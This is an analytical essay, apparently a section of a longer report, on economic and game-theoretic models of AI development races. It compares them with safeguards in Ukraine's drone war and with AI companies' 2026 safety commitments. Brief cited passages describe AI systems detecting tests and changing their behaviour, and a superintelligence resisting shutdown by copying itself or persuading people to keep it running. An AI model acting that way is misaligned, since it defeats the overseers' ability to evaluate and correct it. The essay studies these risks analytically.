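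The example of the missile race is better evidence about secrecy than about safety. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, and American planners who thought they were far behind rushed to build missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Secrecy clearly contributed to the race, but the number of missiles a country builds is weak evidence of how carefully it builds them.

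### When speed beats caution

Armstrong and colleagues assume that rivals calculate their best choice. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whatever has worked for others. A safe developer gives up some of its payoff to take precautions and advances at speed 1. An unsafe developer skips the precautions, keeps that payoff and advances at a higher speed *v*, but loses everything with probability *p*.

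When the final prize is near and much larger than the earnings along the way, two thresholds matter:

- Everyone does better if all play safe when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*v*. An unsafe developer collects the prize *v* times as fast but keeps it only with probability 1 − *p*, so safety pays when *v* × (1 − *p*) is less than 1.
- Players actually drift towards safety only when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*v*). This threshold is higher because an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half.

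If cutting corners makes development 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds for the risk of ruin are 33 and 78 percent. At a 50 percent risk, all developers would be better off if they all developed safely, but they still end up cutting corners. Below 33 percent, Han and colleagues think regulation would do harm by slowing development that is worth the risk. That conclusion is based only on developers' gains and losses, while a government would also have to consider the effects on people outside the race.

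When the prize is far off, steady earnings matter more and caution does better. Players can also start safe and then copy their opponent's last move, which reduces the reward for cutting corners. A war is hard to classify as a race for a near or distant prize, since a government that expects to fight for years may still need a particular weapon this month.

### Newer models make restraint possible

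Several models from 2026 test whether self-interest could lead rivals to hold back. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a catastrophe can be worse than losing, even when the winner takes everything. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a team with an enmity of 1 considers the two equally bad. Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose between pausing, which is safe, and racing, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A safe win has a payoff of 1, and a catastrophe has a payoff of −*C*.

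A simplified version with equal states shows why *C* matters. In it, the loser gets nothing and a state racing alone always wins. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, worth 0.5. Racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × *C*, so neither state gains by breaking a joint pause once *C* is above about 2.3. But if the other side is already racing, pausing just lets it win, so joint racing is also stable. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of trust, because each state would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. In their full model, a high enough *C* makes both states pause whatever the other does, while at a lower *C* the leader may pause while the laggard races.

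They argue that governments are becoming more likely to see catastrophe as very damaging, citing open letters and opinion polls. That evidence is rather thin, because the people who sign letters seldom decide whether a state races, and a leader who expects to lose a war may judge *C* very differently from poll respondents.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no finish line. Two firms earn profits continuously, and each can race, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *β*. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as a single disaster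 rate, the effective hazard, and find two cutoffs.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain | Range if *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*) | Racing, but not lasting joint restraint | Below 0.5 |
| Between the cutoffs | Either racing or restraint | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − *g*) × *α* | Restraint, but not unconditional racing | Above 1 |

In the middle range, both firms would prefer restraint, but neither can bring it about alone. In one example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 1.5 percent less than if it had raced too. That small loss is enough to keep both firms racing.

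In this model, greater enmity can also make joint restraint possible at lower levels of danger. Suppose the hazard is constant whenever the firms are ahead of safety. If *β* rises from 1 to 1.5, so that a rival's progress hurts more, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25 because mutual racing has become less profitable for both firms. Enmity always adds to the danger in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where teams choose only once and can't reward a rival for holding back.

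Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, because a firm that keeps a new system secret for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint therefore survives only if rivals detect new systems quickly. But Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Racing to Ruin* that faster detection does not always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped instead of stopping first.

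In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to measure how much competition speeds up AI development. In the model, three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top experts in every field. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 4 percent. The companies race partly to win the market and partly because each bears only a share of the risk it creates. The contest for the market accounts for 65 percent of the difference in risk, averaged over the order in which the two causes are removed, or 44 percent if the starting risk is 25 percent instead of 75.

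These numbers depend heavily on how Gan set up the model. The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would put half their computing power into research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for companies to compete this hard, not whether they do. The finding about one company slowing down alone probably depends less on the exact numbers. Its rivals slow only partly, and the industry gets much less safety than it would from a rule that binds everyone.

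Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when the same resources are split among more firms, the firms together devote less to safety and more to speed. Above a certain market size, firms race even though success has a negative expected value.

### Why a free safeguard survives

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each unit of safety always reduces capability by one unit. If it reduces capability by *c* units instead, the winner's safety in the two-team case becomes the capability gap divided by *c* × *e*. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity (*e*) of 1, the winner's safety is 0.2 when *c* is 1 and 0.4 when *c* is 0.5. Once *c* falls to 0.2, the winner is completely safe. Halving *c* therefore raises the winner's safety as much as halving enmity does, and it may be easier for engineers to achieve than halving enmity is for diplomats.

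If *c* is zero, both teams choose full safety however much they hate each other. Dropping a safeguard then doesn't improve a team's chance of winning, and it makes victory less valuable because the technology is more likely to fail. The same reasoning applies to the other models. An unsafe developer that is no faster and saves no money gains nothing to offset the risk of ruin. A firm whose profits don't depend on its own progress has no reason to advance faster than its safety work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) states explicitly that competition drives safety down to a minimum if safety work slows the growth of capability. Even a safeguard that carries no competitive disadvantage can backfire in the way Stafford and colleagues describe, by making a state willing to deploy something more powerful, but the state still keeps the safeguard.

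This result holds because the side that drops a safeguard suffers if something goes wrong. If the harm falls entirely on outsiders and the racers don't care about them, neither side has a reason to keep even a safeguard that puts it at no disadvantage.

A safeguard that slows development slightly can be much more likely to be dropped than one that doesn't slow it at all. In the model of Han and colleagues, a developer who cuts corners finishes first and takes the whole prize even if doing so makes development only 1 percent faster. Players then move towards safety only if the risk of ruin is above 67 percent. When luck also affects who wins, a small delay no longer decides the race. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, giving up 0.01 of one's score against an equal rival lowers the chance of winning from 50 to 47.5 percent when decisiveness is 10. Many states would accept that reduction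 for a useful safeguard.

### What the models have in common

Most of these models share four assumptions, though some of them relax one or another:

- Safety trades off against speed or performance. Without this, rivals have nothing to gain by cutting corners.
- The prize is large and mostly goes to one side. If the loser shares the benefits, enmity is low and so is the pressure to cut corners.
- A disaster hurts everyone, including whoever caused it. Han and colleagues start with a setback that harms only the unsafe developer, and find much the same thresholds when others share the harm. Stafford and colleagues also get similar results when only the state that deployed the technology suffers.
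- Each side knows enough about the other to respond. It may not see its rival's capability, but it knows what the rival wants and can work out how it is likely to behave.

The models also treat each state or company as a single player that carries out its own decisions. They use one number for that player's safety level, so they can't represent a crew that ignores the level a minister sets. They are therefore better suited to predicting what a government would like to do than whether the people using the weapon will follow its orders.

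### Is it really a race?

Many people describe AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Abraham, Kavner and Moon apply this model to competition between states in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* disputes this description. Roussel and colleagues cite other critics who call the race a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it could count on the other to do the same.

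Reassurance can solve a trust dilemma, but solving a prisoner's dilemma requires someone to change the payoffs. Recent models suggest that a race can be either kind, depending on how bad a disaster would be. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), shared risks that build up over time could also create conditions for cooperation.

Contributors to Lawfare raise a more basic objection. They argue that AI competition has no finish line, that rivals quickly copy one another's advances, and that being first brings little lasting market advantage. But a race can trap firms even without a finish line, as Fudenberg and Koh's model shows. The point about copying is stronger. Gan finds that if every company published its discoveries immediately, all of them would slow to the pace they would choose together, because none could get ahead. Real copying is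 slower and less complete, so it should weaken the incentive to race without removing it. Being second can even be an advantage. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), some firms rush to deploy while others wait to learn from their rivals' trials.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability, so a state that races to make AI safe may defeat its own purpose. This doesn't show that states won't race. In Gan's model, companies race even though faster development leaves them less time to learn about safety.

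The Lawfare contributors also worry that talk of a race rewards speed over caution. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, this could happen without anyone miscalculating, because racing and restraint are both stable. A government that becomes convinced its rival will never slow down has good reason to race, even if the rival would have stopped.

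## Whether Ukraine's record supports the race models

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, argues that the drone war confirms a general theory of why rivals fail to hold back. The theory covers overgrazed pastures, bank runs and arms races as well as AI. A situation is what Dasdan calls a structural tragedy if it meets five conditions:

1. Several independent players make their own decisions.
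2. Each player either holds back or seeks an advantage, and seeking an advantage harms the others.
3. Seeking an advantage pays better whatever the others do.
4. Every player would be better off if all held back than if none did.
5. Nobody can enforce an agreement, for example because no authority stands above the players or because cheating is hard to detect.

The third, fourth and fifth conditions together create a prisoner's dilemma with any number of players. The third gives everyone a reason to seek an advantage, the fourth leaves them all worse off when they do, and the fifth prevents them from agreeing not to.

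### Counting drones

Dasdan's evidence from Ukraine is the growth in drone use and production. Within two years of the invasion, both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands, and analysts expected Ukraine to make 4.5 million in 2025. This happened despite years of international talks on governing weapons. Dasdan concludes that threats to survival overwhelmed any wish for restraint.

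These numbers show that both armies armed themselves quickly, but not that either gave up a safeguard. An army can change how many drones it builds without changing whether a pilot approves each strike, and vice versa. Ukraine's output more than doubled between 2024 and 2025 if the forecast was right, yet the official approval procedure for new drones stayed the same from May 2024 to March 2026. Units gained a way around that procedure in August 2025, when they could start spending points on unapproved FPVs.

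The growth in drone numbers didn't break any agreement either. The international talks concerned weapons that choose their own targets, and nearly all the drones in Dasdan's count had a pilot. Nobody had tried to forbid that growth, so it is hardly evidence that governance failed.

The fourth condition is also doubtful. Drones have partly made up for Ukraine's shortages of soldiers and shells, so Ukraine would probably be worse off if neither side had them. If so, the drone build-up is not a tragedy by Dasdan's definition, which requires every player to prefer mutual restraint.

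Dasdan also calls the drone war a "conservative lower bound" for the difficulty of governing AI. Outsiders can see and count piloted drones and the factories that make them. If governance fails for these, it should fail more badly for autonomous drones, whose important features are in their software, and worse still for AI spread through whole armed forces. The point about software is right, but the drone war is a lower bound only if it is easier to govern than the other cases in every way that matters. Ukraine and Russia are killing each other's soldiers every day, which makes an agreement between them much harder to reach than one between the United States and China, or between two companies in California.

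Part of the problem is that Dasdan uses "existential" both for a state that may be conquered and for a company that may become obsolete. Bankruptcy is a strong incentive, but it is less severe than conquest because a company's staff can find other jobs.

### Would a state at war deploy AI it can't control?

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, ask a question much closer to the fate of safeguards. They examine whether wars other than those between great powers make people more likely to lose control of advanced AI. Ukraine's war counts, because only one side is a great power. They suggest three ways it could happen:

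- A government short of time and resources deploys a capable AI system before anyone has made sure that its aims match what people intended.
- War drains the state of staff, so it gives AI systems more information, more authority to issue orders and more freedom to act without approval.
- Early choices become hard to reverse, and many AI systems interact in a place where outsiders can't easily see a failure, trace its cause or step in.

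They call this the most speculative of their hypotheses and don't try to quantify it. The hypothesis also assumes that smaller states will get AI capable of escaping human control, and the software on a $400 drone isn't capable of that.

Kempkey and colleagues also give the argument for the opposite conclusion. A mistake in war can be a military or political disaster, so danger may make leaders more wary of unpredictable systems. Four questions would help to settle which effect is stronger:

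1. Does aligning an AI system, so that it pursues the aims people intend, make it less capable in practice?
2. Do decision-makers at war prefer a predictable weapon to a more capable one that they may not be able to control?
3. Does AI strengthen or weaken the institutions that use it?
4. How many decision-makers believe that getting military AI early brings a decisive advantage?

Ukraine's record is most relevant to the second question, and it mostly supports the reassuring answer. Officers kept human approval because they distrusted the software, and units soon stopped using the unreliable AI guidance of early 2024 even though the army badly needed better weapons.

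But a preference for reliable weapons protects people only from unreliability they can see. A commander can see a drone miss a parked tank, but an advanced AI system with the wrong aims might work well for months, and a commander who insists on reliability would choose it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that leading AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour accordingly. Ukrainian officers haven't had to deal with a weapon that does this.

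On the fourth question, some prominent Ukrainians seem to believe in an early advantage, as Zaluzhnyi's 2027 deadline suggests. They may be wrong about how long such a lead would last, because the two armies copy each other quickly, but even a mistaken belief can lead a government to rush.

The evidence on institutions is weaker. Delta's records should make officers easier to hold to account. But Kempkey and colleagues worry most about fragile states where AI replaces officials. Ukraine still has working ministries, auditors and a parliament, so its experience may not apply to a country whose civil service has collapsed.

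Ukraine's record provides almost no evidence on the first question. Letting a drone finish its attack without a radio link trades human control for more hits, but the drone's software has no aims of its own to align. AI companies are a better source of evidence.

### Who suffers when a safeguard fails

Most race models assume that a disaster also ruins whoever caused it, but in Ukraine, who gets hurt depends on which safeguard fails. A mistaken drone strike on a Ukrainian soldier hurts the army that launched it, while one on a resident of an occupied town does that army very little harm. Ukraine's record can therefore support the models' account of caution only where a mistake would hurt the Ukrainian side.

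Advanced AI could fit the race models better than most drones do. Rendall and colleagues argue that if a superintelligent system escaped control, it would endanger the country that built it as much as the country that lost the race. Leaders who believed this would have a strong selfish reason to be careful. Lesser failures, such as a stranger using a chatbot to help make a weapon, would mostly hurt outsiders, and developers would neglect those first if they behaved like armies.

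Ukraine's record may not carry over to AI companies, because they can suffer for harm to outsiders through lawsuits, lost customers and new laws. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, remarked that developers will want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island" for fear of a public and regulatory backlash. The 1979 accident at that American nuclear plant badly damaged the industry's reputation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise lists liability and the benefits of reliable systems among the reasons competition does not always reduce safety. A Ukrainian drone maker faces much less of this pressure, because people in an occupied town can't sue it and aren't its customers.

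Personal risk doesn't guarantee caution either. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 participants chose in each round between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Each unsafe move raised only that player's risk of losing all earnings from the race after a win or tie. Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no significant difference.

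The links with falling behind and with the opponent's last move came from looking through the data after that prediction failed. A participant who was level with the opponent and had just played safe had about 1.8 times the odds of making an unsafe move next if the opponent had just made one. This is suggestive, but it is an association from a short online game. Ukrainian officers, who stood to lose soldiers rather than a small payment, took the risk to their own side much more seriously than the players did.

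### Noticing a failure and correcting it

Armstrong and colleagues' model ends with the first disaster, so nobody learns from it. In Ukraine's drone war, by contrast, crews see most failures immediately and manufacturers can often fix them within weeks. The exceptions are strikes on civilians that no crew sees, and mines that kill people decades later.

AI developers can often correct mistakes too. Anthropic (2026), the American company that makes the Claude models, says it has been improving its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons since it introduced them in May 2025. Detecting the danger has been harder. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But these tests can't show that the risk is high, and by the time a long laboratory study is finished, more powerful models are already available.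 Ukraine's slow pre-war trials had the same weakness, but Ukraine could also learn from what crews saw at the front. AI developers have no acceptable equivalent, because they would have to wait for someone to use a biological weapon made with a model's help.

Superintelligence might make correction impossible. Rendall and colleagues argue that such a system would have reason to stop people from switching it off, and could do so by copying itself across the internet or persuading someone to leave it running. They concede that this is uncertain.

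The same error rate is more dangerous when people cannot recover from a failure. Suppose each new version of a technology has a 2 percent chance of failing badly, and a country deploys 50 versions. With drones, that means one bad failure on average, and engineers can then fix the fault. If the damage from a failure is permanent, the country has a 64 percent chance of at least one such failure. Ukraine's habit of deploying first and repairing later is therefore sensible for most drones, but it would be reckless for a system that nobody could recall.

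### Is there a prize for coming first?

In the simplest race models, the winner takes nearly everything. Nobody has won such a prize in the drone war, because each army soon copied or countered the other's inventions. Ukraine's contest is more like Fudenberg and Koh's race with no finish line. Ukraine is under pressure because of what it would lose in defeat rather than what it would gain by having the first autonomous drone.

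Experts disagree about whether advanced AI offers such a prize. Rendall and colleagues cite writers who think the first country with superintelligence could dominate the world, perhaps by finding a rival's nuclear submarines or building a perfect missile defence. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures would defeat such efforts, and others who expect spies to make any lead short-lived. If these sceptics are right, Ukraine is a fair guide to how an AI race would go; otherwise, the temptation to cut corners on safety near the end of the race could be far greater than anything in Ukraine's record.

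### A real threat or a claimed one?

The threat behind the AI race is much harder to verify than Russia's advance on Kyiv. Donald Trump declares that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a commission set up by the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. But Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were racing to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of this race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that would benefit from lighter rules.

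China's public behaviour doesn't show whether it is racing, because it could be doing so in secret. The United States, however, has repeatedly relaxed its limits on selling advanced chips to China, including Nvidia's H200. Ukraine would never sell Russia better computers for its drones. By allowing the chip sales, the US government shows that it either doesn't think the country's survival depends on the race or isn't acting on that belief.

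In the models, enmity depends on what a side believes, so a false alarm can lower safety as much as a real threat. A false alarm can also come true, because China may start racing if it believes the United States already is. Better information could calm both governments, but it would not have stopped Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

### Safety promises among AI companies in 2026

Race models predict that developers will give up safeguards when a careless rival is close behind. The best documented case is a promise that Anthropic dropped in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's first safety policy in 2023 committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one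 executive saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls this a collective action problem, because if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore gave up the promise in case it became a handicap, much as Finland and its neighbours left the mine ban before anyone had attacked them.

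An appendix to the policy sets out when the company will wait.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead in highly capable AI | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until the lead is gone |
| All competitors at that level have strong protections | To match or exceed them, and to delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better protection that is no harder to adopt | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
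| A careless competitor is close behind | No promise to delay, though it says it would strongly consider pausing |

This is close to the prediction of Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a bigger lead lets the leader be safer. The company promises to wait in only two situations, when it has a lead and when everyone is careful. The second matches the trust dilemma.

But competition was not Anthropic's only reason for the change. In February it also cited the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and a political climate hostile to regulation. Some of the protections it might have needed were also beyond any single company, so competition can't explain their absence. Anthropic quoted a report by the think tank RAND that called the highest standard of security against theft "currently not possible". Anthropic was also heading for a stock-market listing, and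 blaming rivals sounds better to the public than saying that investors would object.

Anthropic also provides good evidence against the race models. It introduced its protections against chemical and biological weapons without waiting for anyone else, and it says the burden on its operations was reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first policy, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers to publish such plans. Rivals can evidently copy each other's safeguards as well as drop them. But for both Anthropic and Ukraine, the protections that survived were mostly those that placed little burden on the side that kept them, which is what the models predict once that burden can vary.

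In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers endorsed slower development within a nine-hour period on 12 September.

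Huamani and Chan (2026) pointed out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the companies could slow their own work at any time. The obstacles were competition, profit, resistance from Trump and a White House that didn't want to lose its edge over China. But OpenAI said it would delay its stock-market listing beyond 2026 while it continued its safety work. Then on 29 September, six American companies signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

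It is too early to say whether these promises count against the race models. Dasdan says a verifiable voluntary pause of at least 12 months by the major developers would refute the theory. By early December, less than three months had passed since the companies endorsed a slower pace, and endorsing a slower pace doesn't mean they have adopted it. A company in a trust dilemma would sincerely offer to slow down if others did, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma might make the same offer and carry on. The two can be told apart only once a company can reliably check on its rivals and still has to decide whether to stop.

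### Does Ukraine understate or overstate the danger?

The best argument that Ukraine's record understates the danger of an AI race is that, where its safeguards held, they did so for reasons that may not apply to advanced AI. Officers could see the software fail, they feared for their own soldiers, and engineers could fix the faults. These checks would weaken if an AI system passed every test while pursuing the wrong aims. Ukraine's protections were poorest for people whose deaths nobody on its side would notice, and a hidden fault in advanced AI could put everyone in that position. Ukraine also had foreign donors who could attach conditions to their help, as the United States did with cluster munitions. Nobody has comparable leverage over the United States or China.

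The best argument that Ukraine's record overstates the danger is that Ukraine was being invaded. A week's delay in delivering drones could kill soldiers, while delaying a model's release mostly loses a company money. Kyiv and Moscow also had almost no prospect of agreeing to limit drones during the war, whereas the leading American developers work under one government that could bind them all with a single law, and Washington and Beijing are still talking. AI rivals also share an interest in avoiding a catastrophe that would destroy even the winner, and Ukraine and Russia have no such common interest. If Ukraine kept several safeguards under these conditions, developers with far less to fear should be able to keep more.

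The second argument is convincing that developers probably face much milder pressure than Ukraine does, but milder pressure could still lead to a bad failure. Suppose such a failure can't be undone, and milder pressure halves its chance in each new version from 2 percent to 1 percent. The chance of at least one in 50 versions would still be about 40 percent.
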